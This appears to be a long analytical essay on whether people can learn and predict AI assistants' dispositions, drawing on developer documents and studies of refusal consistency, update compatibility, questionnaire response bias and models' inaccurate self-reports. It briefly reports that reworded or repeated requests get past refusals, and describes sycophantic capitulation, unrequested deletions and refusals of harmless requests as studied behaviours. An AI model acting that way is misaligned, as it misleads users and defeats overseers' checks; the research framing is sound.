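Attackers can exploit instability as well as patterns, so the risk that they will learn an assistant's patterns doesn't mean it should be hard to predict. Suppose an assistant refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time, at random. Someone who sends the request 22 times has about a 90% chance of getting an answer, and an honest user with a borderline question gets an arbitrary result. Tosato and colleagues cite work in which small changes of wording that preserved the meaning got past models' safety mechanisms.

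An attacker gains nothing from knowing that an assistant refuses a request every time, however it is worded, but does gain from knowing where the exceptions are. How consistently real assistants refuse has to be measured. Where unpredictability is useful, developers can put it in the monitoring around the assistant, for example by not announcing which transactions a human will review, and honest users lose little by not knowing this.

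### Premise 3: experience needs steady behaviour

The most practically important objection to this premise is that good judgement has to respond to context. An agent ought to ask questions when working on a hospital's live database, but a user who tells it to empty a folder of duplicates just before a deadline does not want those questions. An assistant that asks in the first case and not the second can be as easy to learn as the two-rule assistant, which partly answers the objection. But an assistant is harder to learn when good judgement depends on so many details that no short description captures it. Klein and colleagues call it ironic that making agents more adaptable may make them less predictable. They add that the more a system adapts to its operator's working style, the less willing the operator may be to adapt in return.

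Developers face the same conflict when they write down how their models should behave. Anthropic publishes a long document, *Claude's Constitution*, on the intended values and conduct of its assistant Claude, and uses it in training. In the January 2026 version, the company writes that judgement can adapt to new situations and weigh competing considerations in ways that fixed rules cannot, "but at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". Anthropic still generally prefers judgement. It thinks clear rules make most sense when errors would have severe consequences, when there is reason to doubt that individual judgement is robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. The last case also applies to people with bad intentions, who have less reason to keep arguing with an assistant that they know won't give way.

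Anthropic prefers judgement mainly because it wants models to handle situations that nobody has foreseen. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models can exercise judgement in new situations only if they can apply broad principles, which requires understanding why their developers want certain behaviour. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) also argues that attempts to turn moral common sense into a system of rules tend to lose much of it, and that a model following such rules often behaves worse than one relying on its grasp of ordinary human practice. Carlsmith works at Anthropic and helped write the document, but was speaking for himself.

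The document contains some absolute prohibitions, which Anthropic calls hard constraints. Carlsmith explains that the list is short and covers only flagrant cases, such as giving significant help to someone building a biological weapon. Claude is not supposed to build one even to prevent a hundred worse ones. The ban on lying, which includes white lies, is almost as strict.

He admits that someone who reads the document will often be unable to tell what Claude will do, because it directs Claude to weigh several factors and be reasonable. He thinks more tests of the model's behaviour would help, and stricter rules would help a bit, but no set of rules can cover every case. The model's conduct also depends on training data and techniques that are not public. Anthropic itself warns, in the introduction to the current online edition of *Claude's Constitution*, that Claude's behaviour might not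 always reflect the document's ideals.

OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, ranks instructions. In the chain of command set out in its February 2025 edition, developers and users cannot override OpenAI's top-level rules, developers' instructions come before users', and even hints from context can override the guidelines at the bottom. A user who knows this order can often predict whose instruction the assistant will follow when instructions conflict. The order doesn't determine what the assistant will do with an ambiguous request, because working out what the user meant still takes judgement.

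Someone who prefers judgement can answer that people can predict a sensible agent without a rule, by asking themselves what a sensible person would do. Carlsmith holds that models understand moral common sense, and if their behaviour follows it, users could predict a great deal about an assistant they had seen little of. Klein and colleagues wrote that people often predict teammates by consulting their own thinking, but that this does not usually work with machines. The machines they had in mind had not learned from billions of pages of human writing, so the warning may no longer hold. Whether users can predict Claude by putting themselves in its place seems to be the main question in deciding whether rules or judgement make an assistant easier to learn. If they can, the loss of predictability that Anthropic accepts may be small, but otherwise they have to learn a complicated pattern case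 by case.

Rare events are a separate difficulty, because people learn little about them from experience. A developer who has watched a hundred jobs without an exception still can't rule out that the agent skips the question 3% of the time, since an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of never skipping it in a hundred jobs. Nearly everyone will miss an exception that comes up once in ten thousand jobs, and nobody has seen how an AI behaves in a constitutional crisis. People have to base their expectations about such cases on published rules and deliberate tests, much as procedures replace experience in Klein's bureaucracies.

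Premise 3 therefore needs a small change. Tests and published rules, like experience, can correct expectations, but they also depend on steady behaviour. If an assistant changes its decision whenever someone rewords the scenario, a thousand simulated crises can show how often it makes each decision, but not which one it will make in a real crisis. The case for rules is therefore strongest where errors are both rare and severe, and severity is one of Anthropic's own reasons for having rules.

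### The conclusion: from one user to many

An assistant that is safer for each user may not be safer for all of them together. Suppose 10,000 firms use the same assistant to fill in a new tax form, and it has a 1% chance of getting a certain box wrong. If the errors are independent, almost certainly between 70 and 130 firms will send in a faulty form. If the assistant handles the form identically everywhere, there is a 99% chance that no firm sends one and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do. The average is 100 in both cases, but a tax office that can sort out 100 faulty forms may not cope with 10,000.

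Carlsmith would not want all AIs to have the same values or personality, even good ones, because variety brings different perspectives and failures that don't all happen together. He also warns that a goal built into a model's character would have correlated effects across all its copies.

People tend to notice a shared error, and a single correction repairs it everywhere, but this helps little if the damage is immediate. It would be better to have several models that are each steady but differ from one another than to make each assistant more random. Randomness would give every user a less predictable tool, and copies of one model would still share its blind spots. MacAskill and Davidson likewise think the best world probably contains AI systems with many different characters. In practice the choice is limited. Carlsmith counts only three or four leading companies, and different models'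 advice tends to fall within a narrow range. A firm that uses several models to spread its risk also has to learn the habits of each.

### A safety property or an aid to oversight

Learnability makes an assistant safer only if people can act on what they learn. Suppose the coding agent runs overnight on a system where nobody can make backups, stop it or choose its jobs. The version with random exceptions and the version that skips the question only in "temp" folders will destroy the same number of files on average. A developer who has learned the second version's pattern can predict which files are at risk, but can't save them. Asking before a deletion, however, can save a file even if the developer didn't expect the agent to ask.

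Learnable dispositions therefore help people oversee AI, in a broad sense that includes a user deciding to make a backup, a tester looking for faults and a government judging what a rival's AI will do. They reduce harm when the people who can predict the behaviour can also act on it and want to prevent the harm. The objections about flattery and bad intentions concern people who don't want to prevent harm, so they limit the claim without refuting it. Shared errors are a harm to weigh against the benefit, and that harm grows as more people rely on one model.

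How much learnable dispositions help depends on how long a check takes. In the example, knowing about the "temp" folders saves the developer 275 minutes per hundred jobs when a backup takes five minutes. If backups took no time, the developer would make one before every job, and the knowledge would save nothing. It would also save nothing if a backup took an hour, because an unasked deletion loses the developer an hour on average. The saving is largest, at 285 minutes, when a backup takes three minutes. Learnable dispositions are therefore most useful for work in which people have time to check some of what an assistant does but not all of it.

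## Whether people can learn what an assistant will do

The developer with the coding agent saves time only after noticing that the agent skips its question in "temp" folders. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how well people spot such patterns. Online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. If they accepted its verdict, they earned 4 cents when it was right and lost 16 when it was wrong. They could instead press a button that gave the correct answer but paid nothing. The researchers had assigned the defects at random, so inspecting the objects didn't help, and players had to learn where Marvin went wrong to earn money.

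In the simplest version, Marvin failed on every object of one kind, such as small circles, and on nothing else. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and after about 45 rounds worked out that colour didn't matter. Players earned less when the errors fell into two groups instead of one, or when the objects had more visible features.

Random errors outside the group were a bigger obstacle. When Marvin never failed outside the group, the share of players who chose well rose towards 100%, even if Marvin failed only some of the time inside the group. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects inside the group and 15% of those outside, the share stayed close to half.

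This result supports the premise that experience corrects expectations only if behaviour is steady. But in the noisy version, a player who knew the rule would have gained an average of only one cent per accepted object (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1), so some players may have had little reason to look for the rule. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which probably makes learning look easier than it was.

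The players were learning where Marvin's answers were correct, which is a matter of ability, not disposition. A person can predict one well and the other poorly. For example, a user may know that an assistant always hedges about drug doses without knowing how often the doses it gives are right. Most of the experiments with people concern abilities, so they are relevant to the safety argument only by analogy.

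### Guessing one ability from another

Users of a real assistant rarely get 150 similar cases with instant feedback. They see a few answers and guess how well the assistant will answer other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 of these guesses. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models and covered subjects such as mathematics, law and literature.

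For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. When they did, they followed a pattern that a small language model, BERT, could learn from the text of the questions. BERT scored 0.81 at predicting which pairs would lead to a revision, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It predicted that people would revise 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. When a model fails an easy question, people also expect less of it on hard ones, but a right answer to an easy question does little to raise their expectations.

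People often misjudge a model when they use its answer to one question to predict how it will do on another, though this would be a sensible way to judge a person. Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked who was playing where in a football match, but got a nearly identical problem wrong. In each case, seeing the first answer had made people more confident that the model would get the second question right.

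The mismatch can make a more capable model worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second can answer everything the first can and more. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable calculus problem may trust it with all mathematics, and so get wrong answers to questions that a user of the first model would not have asked.

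To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers let BERT stand in for human opinion and scored eight models by

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, b is the estimated human belief that it will be correct, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. With α = 1, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. With α = 99, which suits a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379.

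Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence for this is weak. At α = 99, the much smaller Alpaca scored best, at 0.392, but a gap of 0.013 estimated from 500 sampled pairs is too small to put much weight on the ranking. The models are also several generations old. Still, the reasoning seems sound, because people have more reason to be overconfident in a model that handles hard questions than in one that is visibly weak.

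People seem slow to give up the idea that one ability implies another. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. If people treat dispositions the same way, they will infer one habit from another, as critics of the word "character" warned.

People learn some rules much more easily than others. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) proposes that people can predict even a complex algorithm if it is "available, compact, and aligned". Roughly, this means the algorithm uses a concept that people already have, that forms a single idea, and that the algorithm applies as they would. When an algorithm met all three conditions, 61% of participants formed a largely or completely correct idea of its rule, compared with fewer than 1% when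 it did not. Participants whose idea was completely correct predicted 97.5% of cases, so people who understood a rule seldom had trouble applying it. Many others predicted well with a partly or wholly wrong idea of the rule, but such an idea works only in cases where it gives the same answer as the actual rule.

This helps explain why the digit-sum assistant is so hard to learn even though its rule is short. It also gives some support to the idea that people can predict a sensible assistant by asking what a sensible person would do, as long as they and the assistant agree on what is sensible.

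### Forecasting a chatbot's traits

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) studies something closer to dispositions. Eighty American adults each designed a chatbot to give emotional support in difficult times. They wrote a system prompt of at least 100 characters and predicted, on scales from 0 to 10, how strongly the chatbot would show each of eight traits, such as empathy, formality and sycophancy. About half then saw a circular chart of the traits their prompt was predicted to produce, while the rest saw only definitions. Everyone could chat with the bot for ten minutes and rewrite the prompt.

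The researchers took the "actual" traits from the model's activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. For each trait, they had the model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, respond to situations under opposite instructions, such as to be compassionate or detached. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gave a direction b. If a is the activation at the last token of a participant's prompt, the trait score is

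s = a · b / ‖b‖,

which measures how far a lies in the trait's direction. They rescaled the scores so that 1 corresponds to the highest score that prompts written to express the trait as strongly as possible had reached.

Participants had a fair sense of which prompts would produce more of a trait. Their forecasts correlated positively with the scores for all fifteen traits that could be analysed (counting the two ends of each scale separately and leaving out toxicity, since no prompt scored as toxic), with a correlation of .68 for empathy. But for eleven of the fifteen, the forecasts were too high or too low overall. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and factual than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. Karny and colleagues call this an optimism bias.

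The bias is less certain than the correlations. Someone who gives a chatbot 9 out of 10 for empathy probably means that it will be very kind, without knowing how it compares with the most empathetic prompts another model could write. A mismatch between the two scales would look the same as excessive optimism. The largest errors were also about a trait that is neither good nor bad, since participants expected chatbots to be much funnier and less serious than the scores indicated. The count of eleven also includes both ends of some scales, so expecting too much honesty and too little sycophancy counts as two errors.

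A more basic problem is that the scores describe what happens inside a small model when it reads a prompt. The researchers checked the scores against the prompts' instructions, not against the chatbot's behavior. The scores rose with the strength of the requested trait, closely for empathy but poorly for hallucination. A chatbot could score high on honesty and later flatter its user, and the study would record a user who expected flattery as mistaken.

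People who saw the chart rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 on average, but there is little sign that it helped. They revised their prompts about as often as those who didn't see it, ended up with similar chatbots and felt no more able to predict unintended behaviour. It is unknown whether they actually predicted better, because they made their trait forecasts only before seeing the chart. They reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7), but the chart may not be the cause, since the rise in trust from before the chat to after it did not differ significantly between the groups.

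A later study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), did ask participants to forecast a chatbot's trait scores again after ten minutes of conversation. Those who saw only the chatbot's replies predicted the scores worse after talking to it than before, whether the researchers compared the forecasts with the scores at the start of the conversation, the scores at the end or the average. Displaying activations during the conversation improved the forecasts.

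The safety argument relies on experience to correct people's forecasts, so it is somewhat weakened if ten minutes of experience makes them worse. But ten minutes is very short, and a pleasant first conversation may be a poor sample of what a chatbot does when someone proposes a reckless plan. The same study also provides some weak evidence that steadier behavior is easier to predict. Participants made larger errors about role-playing characters, whose scores moved more from turn to turn, than about plain assistants. The difference was small (0.63 against 0.57) and existed before the conversation started, so the shifting scores cannot fully explain it.

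Neither study had people watch an assistant work for weeks and then forecast whether it would ask, refuse or take a risk in a new case. That experiment matters most for the safety argument. Until someone runs it, statistical predictors can show how much there is to learn. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's beliefs from some of its answers and used them to predict others, such as its decisions from its probability estimates. Weaker models' decisions followed their estimates only loosely. Stronger models came closer to acting whenever the inferred belief passed a threshold, as a person might take an umbrella whenever rain seems more than 40% likely. A threshold is a simple rule that people could learn, but to use it they would also have to guess what the model believes.

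### Knowing how an assistant works

Developers could also tell people about an assistant instead of leaving them to find out. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explanation makes people better at checking an assistant's work. They asked 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools to write a cover letter with one. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the tool. The others watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked, for instance that a language model generates suggestions from the text so far and a filter removes some of them. The researchers then inserted a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

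The longer video taught people more about the system, but it made no measurable difference to how often they asked for suggestions, accepted them, edited them or gave the tool instructions. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the better-informed group submitted letters with more errors for their length and accepted more faulty suggestions per word. They also found the tool easier to use. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have led people to trust it too much.

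The evidence is too weak to conclude that knowledge makes people careless. In the researchers' pilot, with eight people, the better-informed group accepted 11% of faulty suggestions, compared with 22% in the other group. In the main study, 42% of the better-informed group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. The researchers found no sign that this difference explained the result, but with a sample of 48 they could easily have missed it. They also did not correct for multiple comparisons when they analysed which suggestions people accepted.

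The study is more convincing as evidence that learning how a tool produces its suggestions is different from learning where it goes wrong. The video taught only how the tool produces them. Participants noticed the mistakes whichever video they had seen, yet some mistakes still ended up in the letters. This is a difficulty for the first premise of the safety argument, because after a few minutes people could expect errors in 40% of suggestions and still didn't catch them all with a twenty-minute deadline.

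A model's explanations of its own answers have a similar weakness. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation of an earlier answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. A user who becomes much more confident but barely more accurate will probably check the model's answers less often and miss more mistakes.

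How much an explanation helps people predict a model's behaviour depends on the task. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo explain how it summarised a news story or answered a medical question, and then gave it related cases. An explanation might lead a reader to expect the next summary to mention the key event and quote someone. Between 81% and 89% of the expected items appeared in the new summaries, but only 51% to 59% appeared in the new medical advice, where a wrong expectation could do more harm. When the researchers told the model to follow its earlier explanation, all the expected items appeared, so the shortfall came from the model not following its explanations.

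### When an update changes the assistant

Even a user who has learned an assistant's habits keeps that advantage only until the next version. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients.

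Suppose the old system gets 50 of 1,000 patients wrong, all of them among younger patients, whose cases the doctor reviews herself. The new system gets only 20 wrong, but they are patients on whom she has learned to trust it. She therefore misses all 20 errors, and her decisions are worse than before even though the system is more accurate.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In this example, that is 930 out of 950, or 98%. As the doctor's case shows, an update with a high score can still be unsafe if its few new errors fall where people have stopped checking.

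The test used Marvin's assembly line. After 75 of 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, its errors only became rarer. For example, a Marvin that had failed on blue squares now failed only on small blue squares. For others, it began to fail on objects it used to get right. This second group did worse than players whose Marvin never improved, because they had to learn its errors again. The loss was temporary, and their results later settled.

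Updates of this kind happen without anyone intending them. When the researchers retrained prediction programs on 5,000 examples instead of 200, accuracy rose, but the new versions kept only 40% to 76% of the old ones' correct answers. The programs predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, and were far simpler than a language model. Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases that the old version got right. A small penalty lowers accuracy slightly, and a larger one lowers it more. Martinez, Gal and colleagues adapted the penalty to individual users in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), and improved this trade-off by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users.

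Dispositions are harder to protect in this way. An update that only removes errors leaves nobody who relied on the old version worse off, but any change to an assistant's working habits will upset somebody. For example, if a developer leaves an agent running overnight and the new, more cautious version stops at the first file to ask permission, the developer loses a night's work.

The best-known case of a model change disrupting users' habits is OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o, which had been the main model in ChatGPT for more than a year. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Some users protested that they had built their work around the old model, and others that they missed its warmth. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work had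 been a mistake, and promised plenty of notice if GPT-4o were ever retired. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users fifteen days' notice.

The protests show that people notice when an assistant's manner changes and that many of them mind. They don't show how well users could predict what GPT-4o would do, or how much worse they were at predicting GPT-5. Missing a warm tone is also different from being surprised by what an assistant does. GPT-5's release also made ChatGPT's behavior harder to learn, because ChatGPT now chose between a faster model and a slower, more deliberate one for each request, and users could not always tell which model had answered.

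Developers' promises mostly concern when they will retire a model. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised business customers at least 60 days' notice before it retired a public model, and in November of that year it promised to preserve the weights of its public models for as long as the company exists. Anthropic can preserve a model without continuing to offer it, and neither promise covers whether the model's successor will behave the same way. Firms that build products on a model can usually choose a dated version and test the next one before they switch, but people who use a chat app generally have to use whichever version the developer provides.

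How much this matters depends on how fast people learn compared with how often the assistant changes. Suppose the developer with the coding agent needs to see three unrequested deletions to realise that they all happen in "temp" folders. At five deletions per hundred jobs, that takes 60 jobs on average. If a version with different exceptions arrives after 100 jobs, the developer has 40 jobs left to use the knowledge, and saves about 110 minutes instead of 275. If new versions arrive every 50 jobs, the pattern will usually be out of date before the developer finds it. If a release note named the folders, the developer could use that information from the first job and save the full 275 minutes.

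## What a model says about its own tendencies

A release note can name the "temp" folders only if someone has noticed that the agent treats them differently. The cheapest way to find such patterns would be to ask the model. Researchers have given language models psychologists' questionnaires on personality, political views and attitudes to risk. The results look like a person's profile, with a score for each trait. A user could rely on such a profile if the scores measured the traits and the model behaved accordingly.

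### Response bias

Some people agree with almost any statement, so questionnaire designers routinely include reversed statements to detect them. A questionnaire about neuroticism, the tendency to be anxious and easily upset, includes statements like "I worry about things", which an anxious person would agree with, and reversed ones like "I keep my cool", which an anxious person would reject. Someone who agrees with both reveals little about their anxiety. They have a *response bias*, a tendency to pick one end of the scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the question.

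Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, put this into an equation. The answer of respondent i to item j is

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a five-point scale, θᵢ is the respondent's trait, bᵢ is their response bias and εᵢⱼ is noise. The sign kⱼ is +1 for a normal item and −1 for a reversed one. The trait therefore pushes the answers to normal and reversed items in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them all the same way. If a respondent's answers average F on the normal items and R on the reversed ones, the estimates are

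θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m.

Suppose a model averages 4 on both the normal and the reversed items, agreeing both that it worries and that it stays calm. Half the difference between the averages is 0, so its trait score is 3, the neutral midpoint, and its bias is 4 − 3 = 1. A person who averages 4 on the normal items and 2 on the reversed ones has a trait score of 4 and no bias. On a questionnaire without reversed items, both would score 4 and look equally anxious.

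Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item questionnaire on the "Big Five", the broad traits that personality researchers use most: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The models answered each item in a fresh conversation at temperature zero, and the researchers compared them with 20,993 people. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on the normal items will have low averages on the reversed ones. If they differ mainly in bias, the two averages will rise and fall together. With ρ as the correlation between the averages, the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias is

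(1 + ρ) / 2.

For neuroticism, ρ was −.82 among people and +.68 among models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variation between people and 84% of the variation between models. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9 to 16% of the variation between people and 81 to 90% between models. Five of the models picked the same number for every statement, but without them the share for models would still be about 78 to 87%.

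These percentages describe differences between models, so they are easy to over-interpret. If every developer trained its model to have the same calm and friendly character, the models' traits would barely differ, and even a small bias could account for most of the variation. But Meyer and colleagues found that the models' trait scores clustered near the midpoint, where a respondent who ignored the statements would also score.

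More capable models were less biased, but not free of bias. Among the 46 open models, whose weights anyone can download, larger ones had slightly less bias, though the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok, had less bias than the open ones. Their typical bias was about the same as a typical person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large for openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions. Developers have released stronger models since these tests in April and May 2026, so the bias may have shrunk further.

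A model's bias usually had the same direction and a similar size across questionnaires of the same kind, but it was less consistent between questionnaires and tasks. Some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so eagerness to please can't explain the bias. Because it is steady, it is a disposition by the definition used here, much like the habit of picking whichever option comes first, but it has nothing to do with anxiety.

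### Why more questions don't help

A response bias pushes every answer the same way, so Epstein's remedy of averaging doesn't remove it.

Respondents who agree with everything also make a questionnaire look more trustworthy than it is. Psychologists often judge a questionnaire by Cronbach's alpha, which Meyer and colleagues calculate with the Spearman–Brown formula, taking r as the average correlation between items. If ten items correlate at .61 on average, alpha is .94, close to its maximum of 1. The formula gives the same result whether the items correlate because they measure the same trait or because some respondents agree with everything.

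To see which was the case, the researchers added 24 measures of attitudes to risk, for 29 instruments in all. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' answers correlated at .61 on average and alpha was .85 to .96, which would normally count as good evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, where half the items were reversed, the average correlation fell to about zero. Across all instruments, the share of reversed items correlated at −.95 with the consistency of the models' answers. The figure for people was −.41, and their answers remained consistent on the balanced instruments.

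In some of the 24 measures, the respondent chose between gambles, and these measures had the same problem. If the riskier gamble is always option B, a model that favours the letter B will appear to prefer risk. Observing a model's choices is therefore no more reliable than asking it to describe itself, unless the position of the riskier option varies.

A biased model's profile also depends on which items the tester uses. The model that averages 4 on everything looks anxious if the tester uses only normal items and calm if the tester uses only reversed ones. Meyer and colleagues drew up both profiles for every model and found larger gaps between them than for the average person. On their measure, mean bias was 0.09 for the average person, 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.48 for the open ones.

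### Whether the answers stay the same

Researchers disagree about whether models answer questions about themselves consistently, which even a biased respondent can do. Tosato and colleagues, who treat shifting answers as a safety problem, gave open models two personality questionnaires with the questions in 250 different orders, and also tried 100 paraphrases of each question. The models could see their earlier answers, and most tests ran at temperature zero, so only the order or wording changed. Larger models' answers varied less, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

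Whether a standard deviation of 0.3 is large depends on how it comes about. A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3, and few people would call it erratic. But the figure could also be an average over many questions where the answer never changes and a few where it swings from one end of the scale to the other.

Some obvious ways to make the answers steadier failed. When models reasoned step by step before answering, their answers usually varied more, which Tosato and colleagues attribute to the models producing different justifications on different runs. Rewriting the items to suit language models, such as changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", didn't help. Letting models see their earlier answers made the largest models' answers steadier but the smaller models' answers much more variable.

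Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *PTCBench*. They gave a Big Five questionnaire to four models and two agent systems and concluded that each had a stable baseline personality. They measured stability by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in what the test measures rather than from differences between runs. For single runs, it ranged from .67 for GPT-4o-mini to .96 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For averages over repeated runs, it was at least .91 for every system they reported.

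The two studies can disagree because they varied different things. Tosato and colleagues changed the order and wording of the questions, while Yu and colleagues mostly repeated the same questionnaire at a low temperature of 0.2, shuffling only the answer options. The first study mainly tests perturbation stability and the second mainly tests sampling stability, and a model can pass one test and fail the other.

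Yu and colleagues' method also favoured steady results, because they reran a trial if its runs disagreed too much, with an intraclass correlation of 0.8 or less for the averaged scores. The figures for averages are also high partly because averaging itself raises reliability. By the Spearman–Brown formula, single runs that correlate at .67 give a five-run average with a reliability of .91, but a user who asks once gets a single run, which is less reliable.

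The same study found large shifts when the prompt described a life event. With a prompt about a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism score rose by 11.6 points on a scale that goes up to 60. But the prompt included an instruction to become fully immersed in the situation, so a model that follows instructions ought to answer differently. The shift is therefore weak evidence about how steady a model is when it isn't asked to play a part.

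### From answers to behaviour

A model's steady answers about itself would be of little use if they didn't match what it does. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested both how steady the answers were and whether they matched behavior. In a comparison of six base models with their post-trained versions, post-training reduced the variability of answers by 40% for the Big Five and by 45% for self-regulation.

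Twelve post-trained models then completed tasks from psychology. In one, the model decided how many cards to turn over when some brought gains and others losses. In another, it judged a moral dilemma and then saw the same dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion. Only about 24% of the associations between a self-reported trait and behavior on a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only the largest Qwen model was clearly better than chance, at 82%. Instructing models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had little effect on how often they gave in to the user.

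Comparing models with people may be too strict a test of their self-reports. If models that call themselves agreeable reliably gave in *less* often, anyone who knew this could still use their answers to predict their behaviour. Broad traits also predict people's particular acts poorly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) found that questions about a specific behaviour predict it better than Big Five questions do, at least within the same conversation.

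A related objection is that human questionnaires cover the wrong things. A model doesn't go to parties, so its answer to "I like to go to parties" may mean nothing. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 new items about things assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers were very steady and fell into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

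Contreras also collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same five traits. On average, the models' self-descriptions correlated with these ratings at only .09, below even Mischel's "personality coefficient" of .20 to .30. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78, so inconsistency among them can't explain the result. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at .40, but with 25 models even that could be chance, and models' self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words they wrote.

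A developer who checks a model's description of itself against another model's judgement could miss that people see its behaviour differently. For responsiveness, models' self-descriptions correlated at .53 with ratings by other language models, but at only .18 with people's ratings of the same behaviour. The difference is only just statistically significant, so the finding needs replicating. If it holds up, the two sets of models may share an idea of a good assistant that doesn't match what people see.

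### A forecast about AI assistants in general

Comparing models tells a buyer which one is more cautious, but someone who already uses an assistant needs to know *where* it is cautious, and could ask the assistant itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine evaluations of behaviour to test whether models can answer such questions. They tested six smaller models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), running the leading models both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

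One evaluation measured sycophancy. A model answered exam questions in 57 subjects, and a user then insisted that a different answer was right. For each subject, the researchers recorded how often the model abandoned a correct answer. They also asked the model to estimate how often it would do this, and calculated the correlation between its estimates and its behaviour across the subjects. A model that gives the same estimate for every subject scores zero, because its estimates don't show where the risk is higher. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, estimated 0% for all 57.

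The researchers gave the models increasing amounts of information and, at each step, also tried asking about someone else or asking someone else.

| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | .04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, given the same description | .16 |
| The model, shown its own past record | .19 |
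| A different model, shown the same record | .28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | .24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | .28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the exact questions | .35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | .53 |

Giving models more information made their answers more accurate, but asking them about themselves did not. When they could see the exact questions, they did as well when asked about "capable AI agents in general" (the difference between .24 and .28 is small enough to be chance). Their answers about themselves also matched other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (.25 compared with .27).

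Blandfort and Pawar think the models are drawing on a general picture of AI assistants learned from text, since ordinary training doesn't reward a model for tracking its own habits. They also suggest that knowledge of these habits would be hard to acquire. When a model processes a prompt, it computes something about its reply to that prompt, but the rate at which it gives in over thousands of prompts doesn't appear in any one of these computations. The model may therefore have no internal signal from which to report that rate.

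### How much a model could have known

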